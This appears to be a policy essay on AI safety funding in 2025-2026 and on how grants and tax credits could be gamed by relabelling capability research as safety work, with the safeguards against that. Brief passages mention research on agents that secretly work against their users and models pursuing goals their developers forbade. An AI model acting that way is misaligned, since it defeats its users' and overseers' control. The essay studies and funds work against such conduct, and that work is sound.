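Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, gives rough totals for 13 funders.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
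| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Some of these figures are targets or guesses, and money that one funder passes to another can appear twice. Even so, if the funders follow their plans, the total will have roughly tripled in a year.

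Estimates of how much AI safety funding pays for research depend on what they include. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the foundation's commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million from the foundation (then called Open Philanthropy) for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder. Both 2024 figures may be right, because the larger one also covers security and fieldbuilding, which includes training people to enter the field. But the larger figure is 14 times the smaller, so anyone estimating the share of funding that went to relabelled work would first have to decide which total to use.

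The totals also change after the year has ended. Manifund's figure for one of Coefficient's funds in 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within a few weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Government programmes are much smaller. The best documented is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in July 2025 with £15 million. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. The government promised a second round that summer, but UK AISI's website for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, now says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. In the United States, Manifund lists AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency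 DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and robustness.

Companies give grants too, often in computing power instead of cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own service for training models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Such a gift probably costs the company less than its face value, and it brings researchers to the company's product.

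### Who has a reason to relabel

These grants are too small to be worth much effort for a company that builds the largest models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes such companies as ones whose models cost tens of millions of dollars in computation to train. The Alignment Project's entire funding would have paid to train perhaps one such model. Its largest grants are £1 million, roughly 0.01 per cent of the $10 billion capability budget in the earlier example.

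Large companies are paying into the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen. Companies have more to gain from using the safety label in their public statements, or from a tax credit that covered their own payrolls, than from the fund.

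University groups, by contrast, have a strong financial incentive to relabel their work. The Alignment Project's average grant is about £450,000, which could pay several researchers for a year or two. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applicants competed for the 60 places, so an average applicant had about a 7 per cent chance and an expected gain of over £30,000. Redescribing an existing project costs far less than that. The successful projects come from fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The programme is meant to attract newcomers from such fields, who are also the applicants most likely to have an unrelated project to redescribe.

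Specialist non-profits receive some of the largest grants. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from several funders to another research non-profit. These organisations do little or no capability research that they could relabel as safety research.

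They can still do dual-use research. Coefficient also approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI capabilities. *Expert Survey* (2025) treats such forecasting as research on AI reliability and security, because governments need to know what is coming. But one participating expert worried that the capability advances it enabled might offset the benefit to safety. That would not be relabelling, since Epoch's funders know what it does.

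Larger sums and faster decisions could make relabelling easier. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the foundation approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams, or about $23 million per person this year. But Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than open applications, so its staff often know a group's work before offering it money. The quickest decisions elsewhere involve small amounts. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives rapid grants that are based on a 15-minute application and average about $3,000.

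### What company papers reveal

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into the category that fitted it best, mainly by reading its title and abstract.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
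| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms (deliberately misaligned models for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The largest category is also the closest to product development. It includes RLHF, but also research on scalable oversight, which has less immediate commercial use.

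Excluding every paper on human feedback would reduce the total from 80 to 49. Also excluding papers on interpretability and robustness, on the grounds that both can improve products, would leave 20. Few people would exclude that much, but the amount of safety research the companies have published could vary fourfold depending on the definition. Delaney and colleagues leave the question open, writing that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research".

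These counts are not evidence of relabelling, because no subsidy depended on them and Delaney and colleagues, not the companies, decided which papers were relevant. The counts are also a poor measure of spending, since one paper may have taken two people a month and another a team of twenty a year. Companies may also keep safety research unpublished because it would help attackers or competitors, which Delaney and colleagues consider a potentially significant limitation.

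Companies are expected to have little incentive to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and three papers were found on the three subjects combined, which fits that expectation. A company that sells a chatbot will improve its training on human feedback without any subsidy. By contrast, a grant for multi-agent safety is less likely to pay for work that a company would have done anyway, and the company would have fewer existing projects to relabel as multi-agent safety.

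Reviews of academic research do not measure relabelling. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) sorts safety papers by method and separates theoretical work from work based on data, but it does not separate safety from capability. It does mention that earlier research on simulated agents was motivated mainly by technical problems in reinforcement learning, so some of what now counts as safety research began as something else. Counting papers by keyword would be even less useful, because an author who relabels a paper adds the safety keywords.

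### A small sample of funded projects

Lists of funded projects are more direct evidence of where the money went, but most funders sort them by topic. Open Philanthropy grouped the alignment grants in one earlier round, worth $15.7 million, by research direction, including "techniques for enhancing human feedback". *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outsider's analysis, sorted 89 organisations backed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund only into broad causes such as AI and biosecurity, based on a brief look at their websites.

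The table classifies five projects by the definitions used so far. UK AISI chose the first three to illustrate the range of the Alignment Project. The other two come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which covers a fund backed by AI companies and gives little more than project titles.

| Project | Aim | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | A system that tracks how trustworthy its information is and checks its own hypotheses | Dual-use, mainly safety |
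| Mechanism design (Yale and MIT) | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems | Safety |
| Energy Conserving Descent (Stanford) | A more predictable way to train models | Doubtful |
| Scheming monitors (Apollo Research) | Detecting AI agents that secretly work against their users | Safety |
| BioSentinel (Caltech) | Using AI to detect certain biological threats | Doubtful |

BioSentinel is a doubtful case because it seems to use AI rather than study it. It may well protect people from someone who misuses AI to design a weapon, but it would be just as useful against a weapon designed without AI. The doubt is therefore about the boundary between AI safety and biosecurity, not about capability research.

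The Stanford project is harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards models that behave as intended, and the researchers will test this directly. They will also test whether changing the model's internal design can speed up training and improve performance, which is capability research on any definition.

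This is not deceptive, since UK AISI itself mentions the performance tests. The project also fits the programme's definition, because under UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* a project can qualify by studying how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. To judge whether the grant changed the research, an outsider could compare the proposal with what the group wrote about the optimiser before the programme existed. If the safety experiments are new, the grant has led to at least some real change in the research.

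UK AISI's selection process makes even that comparison difficult. Its staff worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants to "sharpen their theory of change", meaning the argument for how a project would lead to safer AI. This advice may have improved the research or only its description, and the final proposals would look much the same either way.

Five projects are too few to estimate the share that is capability research, and UK AISI and the table's other source did not pick them at random. Even if they had, with one doubtful capability project among the five, the true share could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent.

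### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

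Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to its promised 20 per cent. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

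The sources may well be right, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its pledge because the wording was too vague. One source told Kahn that even the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20 per cent. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the pledge might have meant 20 units every year, or 80 in all. It might also have meant 20 units in all, either at five a year or at one or two a year until the fourth year, when the team would receive the rest. On that last reading, OpenAI has not yet missed its deadline, because the fourth year ends in July 2027.

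The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", so the amount stayed fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, an allocation that was 5 per cent of the total in the first year would be about 0.6 per cent in the fourth. People who cite the pledge often overlook this. Haykel, for example, describes it as 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget when arguing for a tax credit. Arbel's statement that the team got only 1 or 2 per cent may also be poorly supported, because Kahn's article uses those numbers only as an example of how OpenAI might have delayed most of the allocation.

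It was unclear which work counted toward the commitment. In a later reply to senators, OpenAI described it as a commitment to "AI safety" over "a multi-year period", without mentioning the Superalignment team. Under that description, the company could presumably have counted the computing power it used for RLHF on its products, and might have met the target without giving the team any more.

There is no evidence that OpenAI relabelled capability research as safety research. People inside the company complained that it withheld resources, which relabelling could have hidden. The case is an example of a quota that nobody outside the company could verify.

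*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed new quotas of this kind, with minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. The paper models whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also slows that research, which leaves more time for safety progress that needs no dedicated computing power. Relabelling capability research as safety research would remove both the extra computing power for safety and the extra time, because the same engineers would continue the same experiments at the same speed. The proposal's transparency requirement might make relabelling harder.

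### Whether the Chinese estimate carries over

Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research, the best measured figure for any research subsidy. Their estimate is for large Chinese manufacturers seeking a tax cut, while most AI safety money goes to non-profits and universities that apply for grants or receive them by invitation. There is therefore no good reason to believe that the same share applies to the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026, which would put relabelling at about $450 million.

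Relabelling could be worse in AI. A company can openly defend reporting RLHF as safety research, whereas a Chinese firm that reported office salaries as research had to hide it. Haykel's proposed credit would also cover eight broad areas, and the largest AI developers have far more capability research to relabel than a typical manufacturer has office costs. If Congress adopted such a credit, the relabelled share might exceed 24.2 per cent.

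Other differences suggest less relabelling, at least for grants. In the Alignment Project, expert reviewers read the full proposals of shortlisted applicants, whereas a tax office sees mostly accounts. Grants also have no spending threshold to reach, and a weak proposal has to compete with hundreds of others.

The mix of recipients probably matters more than any of this. Suppose that $1 billion of the $1.85 billion goes to organisations with no capability research to relabel. Even if the others relabelled at the Chinese rate, the relabelled amount would be about $206 million, or 11 per cent of the $1.85 billion. If only $350 million went to recipients with capability research, it would be $85 million, or less than 5 per cent. Nobody has published how the money is actually divided between the two groups.

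The Chinese method would not work here either, because it needs accounts that show both kinds of spending. Universities do not publish how much their machine learning groups spend on safety research and on capability research, and neither do the large AI developers.

### What can be bounded

For American tax credits the amount of relabelling under a safety category is zero, because Congress has not created one.

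Only recipients that do other research can relabel it as safety work, so the relabelled share of grant money cannot exceed the share that goes to them. Published figures allow a partial estimate of this limit. The four large grants that Coefficient Giving describes in its September post total about $308 million, nearly a third of what it expects to commit in 2026. Three went to organisations dedicated to alignment or to tracking AI, and the fourth went to a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. That leaves more than two-thirds of the foundation's money, and many recipients of that money may also have nothing to relabel.

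Outsiders cannot yet complete the calculation because funders do not publish enough. In the autumn, Coefficient's two relevant public lists showed about $287 million of grants for 2026, although the foundation had committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund notes that the lists omitted the $160 million grant to Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety, but it had not published the recipients by November.

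The amount of capability research that safety grants have caused is even harder to bound. With a complete list of projects, independent readers could count those that look like capability work and measure how often they disagree with each other, but they still wouldn't know what each group would have done without the grant. Michaelowa and Michaelowa could at least compare thousands of aid projects across many years and governments, while most AI safety funding is too recent for such a comparison.

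Any estimate might also go out of date quickly. Coefficient's chief executive expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That projection covers giving to all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. But if a twentieth of the money went to AI safety, the field's funding would roughly double, which might give researchers who now have no reason to label their work as AI safety a reason to do so.

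## Rules and checks that limit relabelling

Funders can guard against relabelling from the time they write the call for proposals or the tax rule until someone reviews the funded work years later. Most of the experience with such safeguards comes from outside AI, but at least two large funders have written rules specifically for AI safety research.

### Exclusion clauses

An exclusion clause lists work that a subsidy will not fund, even if the work seems to fit the qualifying definition. This makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety research, because a plausible link to safety is no longer enough to qualify.

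The US National Science Foundation (NSF) put several such clauses into a $20 million programme that it ran with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for research on AI systems whose safety rests on rigorous evidence. It excluded proposals that studied a learning system without also studying its safety, and work that increases safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a team could not win a grant for a more accurate image classifier by pointing out that it would also make fewer dangerous mistakes.

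The scope of this exclusion is debatable. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post announcing the programme, described research with large side effects on capability as out of scope. A commenter thought the clause excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. On that reading, a tool for understanding models could qualify even if it improved capability more than safety. The wording favours the commenter's reading, because "primarily" allows a project with two aims and "standard" allows a capability gain that familiar tests do not measure.

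To support the clauses, NSF required every proposal to have four labelled sections, including a safety plan, which set out the conditions under which the system would be safe, and a plan for testing this. If a section was missing, NSF returned the proposal without review. A few sentences about safety would not meet these requirements, but an applicant could still write a thorough test plan for a minor safety property of a capability project. NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million. Nobody seems to have compared the funded projects with the clauses, so it is not known how well the clauses worked.

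Open Philanthropy (2025) used a different criterion in a call for proposals covering 21 research areas. In the section on jailbreaks, it asks for cases in which a model competently pursues a goal that its developer tried to forbid, not cases in which the model misunderstands or makes things up, because it expects those failures to fade as models become more capable. The criterion therefore excludes safety gains that ordinary capability research would probably bring anyway. Open Philanthropy admits that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of failure, and an applicant could describe a confused model as a scheming one. Partly for this reason, it prefers experiments on agents, where researchers can show that a model pursues the same goal over several steps or in varied situations.

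Excluding an activity from a tax credit can lead to disputes over what the exclusion covers. The American research credit does not cover routine quality-control testing or research done after commercial production begins, according to govinfo's *Credit for increasing research activities*. GAO's *The Research Tax Credit's Design and Administration Can Be Improved* (2009) found that companies and the IRS disagreed over when production begins. IRS officials also told GAO that nothing clearly separates ordinary quality control from testing that qualifies, so they decide case by case. A safety credit that excluded routine product testing would probably cause the same dispute over the tests a company runs before releasing a model.

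The statute also applies its conditions separately to each product, process or piece of software, and companies must divide their costs the same way. A similar rule could limit what companies gain from small changes made to fit a definition. The company that added a $50,000 safety test to a $20 million project could then claim only the cost of the test, if the law treated the test as a separate item.

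### Comparing safety gains with capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika's test of whether a project improves the balance between safety and capability comes with a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) completed it in *Representation Engineering* for a method that reads and alters a language model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Asked how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, they replied that the method nudges the behaviour of a fixed model and so does not broadly improve its capabilities. When asked how the work might speed up capabilities or increase risk, they said that people might worry less about deceptive AI, and that developers or countries might then race harder.

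Such questions make it harder to describe a project without mentioning its capability side. Another question on the questionnaire is whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", and OpenAI would have found it hard to answer no for InstructGPT.

But the researchers assess their own work. For *Representation Engineering*, they included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who designed the questionnaire. The main question is also how the project improves safety more than capabilities, which presupposes that it does. Zou and colleagues note that no single answer decides whether work is relevant to reducing risk. A funder could use the answers to start a discussion with applicants, but not to decide whether they pass.

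Measurements are harder to talk around. A funder could test a model before and after the project and subtract the safety gain that usually comes with greater capability:

safety surplus = safety gain − b × capability gain

Here b is how many points a safety score typically rises across models for each point of capability. Suppose b is 0.8. A method that raises safety by 6 points and capability by 5 has a surplus of 6 − 4, or 2 points. A method that raises safety by 3 points and leaves capability unchanged ranks higher, with a surplus of 3. The formula also gives a surplus of 4 to a method that leaves safety unchanged and lowers capability by 5 points, so the funder would also have to require that safety improve.

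This comparison treats some projects more fairly than a list of approved benchmarks would. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over ordinary prompting, without building a more capable model. A funder that refused to count TruthfulQA because scores on it tend to rise with capability would have dismissed the result.

Applicants could still game a before-and-after test. A company can choose a weak starting model, pick a capability benchmark that its method doesn't affect, or publish the safer version and keep a more capable one for its product. The funder can prevent some of this by choosing the models and benchmarks itself, preferably after the research is finished. Because the results come after the award, the funder could use them only to decide whether a team gets the final instalment.

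### Why a correlation threshold could become a target

Ren and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should also report its capabilities correlation. This takes little effort. Problems would arise if a funder made a low correlation a condition of funding, for instance by paying only for progress on benchmarks with a correlation below 40 per cent, the level Ren and colleagues treat as low.

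The designer of a benchmark with a 45 per cent correlation with capability would then have a strong reason to lower that figure to 39. Leaving a few models out of the sample might be enough, since chance alone moves the correlation by far more than six points when there are only two or three dozen models. The designer could also add questions that weaker models get "right" by knowing less, as on the test of weapons knowledge. These would offset the questions that track capability, so the total could show almost no correlation even though neither set of questions had become a better test of safety.

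Even a worse benchmark could pass. Random noise in the scores weakens any correlation, roughly as follows:

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation that is not noise)

If the true correlation is 80 per cent and three-quarters of the variation in a benchmark's scores is noise, the measured correlation is about 0.8 × √0.25, or 40 per cent. A funder would therefore need to check that the benchmark gives similar results when repeated, and to measure the correlation on models that its designer did not choose.

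Successful safety training can raise the correlation, so a threshold could also end funding for research just as it begins to work. Publishing the correlation without tying funding to it avoids most of these problems, but reviewers still have to decide how to interpret it.

### Expert review before the award

Reviewers can refuse a relabelled project before the funder spends money on it. NSF normally sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts, and a staff member then makes a recommendation. For the safety programme, NSF also told reviewers to judge the safety plan and the plan for testing it. As the AIDS grants showed, reviewers may not check a project's relevance unless the funder asks them to.

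Nobody appears to have measured how many relabelled proposals review panels catch. The panels' main weakness is that they judge what researchers promise to do, not what they later do. NSF requires yearly progress reports and a public summary at the end, and it delays further funding and any pending proposals for researchers who fail to submit either. A researcher who drops the safety half of a project but files every report on time is less likely to be penalised.

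Review is also expensive, though the cost depends on how the funder organises it. The Alignment Project had more than 800 applicants, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If screening an application cost £500 and reviewing a full proposal cost £5,000, for example, screening everyone and fully reviewing the shortlist would cost about £905,000. That is about £15,000 per award, or 3 per cent of the average grant. If experts fully reviewed all 800, the cost would be about £67,000 per award, or 15 per cent. These figures leave out the time that unsuccessful applicants spent on their proposals, which could easily cost more than the review.

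In a small field, the people best able to judge a proposal may have trained or published with the applicant. They may unintentionally favour colleagues or their own approach to safety. NSF requires a list of everyone involved in a project so that it can avoid conflicts of interest when choosing reviewers. It also barred the staff of its two partner foundations from taking part in proposals and made the award decisions itself. But applicants may suggest reviewers and name people to avoid, and outsiders cannot check for favouritism because the reviews are confidential. Reviewers from neighbouring fields would have fewer ties to applicants, but they might be more easily misled by safety vocabulary.

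### Self-assessment and later audit

Any review of a tax credit claim usually comes after the claim is made. This costs little when nobody challenges the claim, but the evidence gets weaker over time. IRS officials told GAO that some consultants interviewed a company's managers about one year's research and then applied the answers to several earlier years. GAO pointed out that a company's own experts have a reason to overstate how much time their colleagues spent on research, and that the IRS cannot verify such estimates.

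The obvious remedy is to require records made during the work. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies describes a Tax Court case in which the judge insisted on such records and would not accept a detailed study written later instead. For a safety credit, a company might have to state the safety question and the planned test before a project begins. It could not then search its finished projects for ones that happen to fit. But it could file a safety statement for every project it starts, so inspectors would still need to read some of the statements.

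Companies can also ask for a ruling in advance. Britain has offered this to some small companies for years, but BDO's *R&D tax relief advance clearances* reports only about 80 applications in 2023/24, roughly one for every 700 claims by small and medium-sized companies for 2022–23. BDO adds that the process could be hard to use and did not give full certainty. In May 2026 HMRC began a pilot that lets companies ask about particular points, including whether a project meets the definition of research. HMRC aims to reply within 40 days, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026).

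Honest companies with borderline projects would gain most from advance rulings. A company that means to relabel has no reason to ask for one, so a voluntary scheme is unlikely to stop it. Mandatory rulings would stop it, but the tax authority would need enough specialists to answer every company. A government could limit the work by requiring advance rulings only for the largest claims, where AI developers would also have the most capability research to relabel.

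### Consistent accounting

A baseline rule fails if a company can change its definition of research between the baseline year and the year of the claim. American law addresses this with a consistency rule, which requires a company to calculate its past research spending on the same basis as its current spending, even if it can no longer amend its tax returns for the earlier years.

In an example from the Treasury regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, a company claims a type of expense in 2001 that it had never before treated as research. It must then also count any similar expenses from its base years, 1984 to 1988. If the legal definition has narrowed since then, the company removes the base-year expenses that no longer count, which works in its favour by lowering its baseline.

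The company in the first section spent $10 million on safety research before the credit began and $13 million afterwards, and it relabelled $12 million of unchanged instruction-following work. To see how the rule would affect a safety credit, suppose now that the government pays 20 per cent of the increase over the earlier year.

| | Without the consistency rule | With the consistency rule |
|---|---|---|
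| Safety research in the earlier year | $10m | $10m |
| Instruction-following work added to the earlier year | $0 | $12m |
| Baseline | $10m | $22m |
| Reported this year | $25m | $25m |
| Apparent increase | $15m | $3m |
| Credit | $3m | $0.6m |

With the rule, the apparent increase equals the true one, so relabelling the old work earns nothing. The inspector only has to check that the company classifies instruction-following the same way in both years, and does not have to decide whether it counts as safety research.

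The rule does not stop a company from relabelling new capability work. If the instruction-following team had grown from $12 million to $20 million, the company would report $33 million against the same $22 million baseline. It would collect $2.2 million, including $1.6 million for the growth of a product team. This gap is serious because the industry's capability budgets are growing quickly.

A minimum baseline can also make the consistency rule ineffective. American law sets the base at no less than half of the current year's research spending. Suppose a safety credit had the same minimum and the company's reported spending rose to $60 million. Its baseline would be $30 million whether its earlier spending was $10 million or $22 million, so restating that earlier spending would make no difference. The IRS's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) tells examiners that correcting the base years may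 hardly matter for a company at the minimum. ARI's proposed credit compares each year's spending with the previous year's, so it would need a consistency rule written for that comparison, because the wording in the statute refers only to the percentage that companies calculate from their base years.

Courts have enforced the rule. The IRS guide cites a 1995 case in which a company claimed the credit for a type of project that it admitted it had also run in its base years. The company had destroyed the records and could not say how much it had spent then, so the court refused the credit. To help spot a suspicious baseline, the guide also suggests that examiners ask why research was a much smaller share of sales in the base years than it is now, and whether old annual reports support the figures.

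A company could try to avoid the rule by claiming that this year's work is unlike its earlier work, perhaps after renaming a familiar training method. Old records may settle the dispute, but honest companies can lose their records too. GAO reported in 2009 that many companies had poor records from the early 1980s, or none, and could not adjust them accurately for later changes in the definition. It suggested that Congress update the base years or abolish that version of the credit, but according to GAO, Congress had done neither by February 2026. A new safety credit could avoid the problem by using recent years as the base and requiring companies to keep payroll and computing records from the start.

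### Random recoding and repayment

A funder can estimate how often its label is wrong by having independent experts reclassify a random sample of funded projects. The experts should see the full records but not the original label. It would help to mix in some ordinary machine learning projects that never received the subsidy. If the experts classed 30 per cent of those as safety research, the funder would know that its definition was too loose.

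The closest precedent is Britain's random audits of claims for research tax relief. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) reports that the first results raised the estimated rate of error and fraud among small companies in 2020–21 from 5.5 to 24.4 per cent. HMRC's earlier methods had missed most of the error and fraud. Outsiders can also use such estimates to hold the funder to account, as the National Audit Office did with HMRC's accounts for 2024–25.

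The sample of grants that experts recode has to be fairly large. If they reject four out of 20, the true failure rate could be from about 6 to 44 per cent. A fund with 60 projects might as well recode all of them. Two experts should read each project separately, because they will often disagree about dual-use research, and a funder should not demand money back when its own experts cannot agree. Recipients can tailor their reports to the experts, so the experts also need to see budgets and experiment logs.

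Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If auditors check 5 per cent of claims and a company whose label is rejected repays only what it received, it keeps on average 95 cents of every dollar it gains by relabelling. To remove the gain, the government would have to add a penalty of 19 times the repayment, which no court is likely to accept for a borderline project. The deterrent may be even weaker in practice. IRS officials told GAO that many companies settled for half of their claim as soon as the IRS challenged it.

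For large companies, auditors can use a better method, which is to check a sample of projects and apply the rejection rate to the whole claim. Suppose a company claims for 200 projects of similar size, and auditors recode 20 of them and reject five. They could then reduce the whole claim by a quarter. On average, this would remove all the credit the company had gained by relabelling, without the need for a penalty. The estimate for any one year would be imprecise, because five rejections out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. Auditors could examine more projects to narrow that range, or use its lower end to avoid reducing the claim too much.

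This does not work for a university group with a single grant. The group has usually spent the money on salaries by the time the experts read its records, and research often departs from the plan for good reasons. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 per cent of the claims it examined at random, though far more broke the rules. It would be fairer to demand repayment only if the group never did the safety work it described, and otherwise to take the result into account when the group next applies.

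### What strict rules cost

Every safeguard that rejects relabelled work will also reject some safety research. Suppose 100 teams apply for $1 million each, 80 with real safety projects and 20 with relabelled capability projects. Lenient reviewers accept 95 per cent of the real projects (76) and 60 per cent of the relabelled ones (12). Strict reviewers accept 70 per cent of the real projects (56) and 10 per cent of the relabelled ones (2).

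| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Real safety projects funded | 76 | 56 |
| Relabelled projects funded | 12 | 2 |
| Total cost | $88m | $58m |
| Cost per real project | $1.16m | $1.04m |

Strict review gives better value per project and wastes $10 million less, but it turns away 20 more real projects. If a real project is worth $1.5 million to society and a relabelled one is worth nothing, the two approaches do equally well. If real projects are worth more, lenient review is better.

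Strict rules do less harm when money is scarce. A fund with 800 applicants for 60 places can replace each good project it refuses with another, so it loses little unless the rules exclude the best ideas. A tax credit has no waiting applicants to replace a refused project, and a company whose project fails the definition may drop it. This favours strict rules for grants and more tolerant ones for tax credits. But tax inspectors are worse than expert panels at recognising relabelled work, so a broad credit needs the consistency rule and random recoding more than a grant programme does.

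Paperwork falls hardest on small applicants. If a claim costs $20,000 to prepare, a company that spends $100,000 on research gains nothing from a 20 per cent credit, while for a company that spends $100 million the same cost is 0.1 per cent of the credit. One consulting firm told GAO that it had moved all its clients to project-by-project accounts, which the clients had found extremely difficult. Other advisers said many companies would not do this just to claim the credit. In Britain, ICAEW reports that the new information requirements have significantly burdened companies. It adds that the government is considering a spending minimum for claims, which would save inspectors' time but exclude the smallest projects and create another notch.

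Uncertainty about which projects qualify also weakens a subsidy. A company that sees a 60 per cent chance that inspectors will accept its project will treat a 20 per cent credit as worth about 12 per cent, and will do less additional research than if acceptance were certain. A broad definition that inspectors apply predictably may therefore produce more safety research than a narrow one that is hard to interpret.

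The two AI safety calls show how a narrow rule can exclude work that other experts value. NSF would not fund research on securing AI systems against adversaries. Two years later Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund NSF's programme, listed jailbreaks first in its own call and marked them as a favourite topic, though it was more interested in models that misbehave without being attacked. Neither choice was unreasonable, and a researcher turned away by one funder could apply to the other. Several funders with different narrow definitions can together support a wide range of research. A national tax credit usually has only one definition, so a mistake in it affects every company that might claim.
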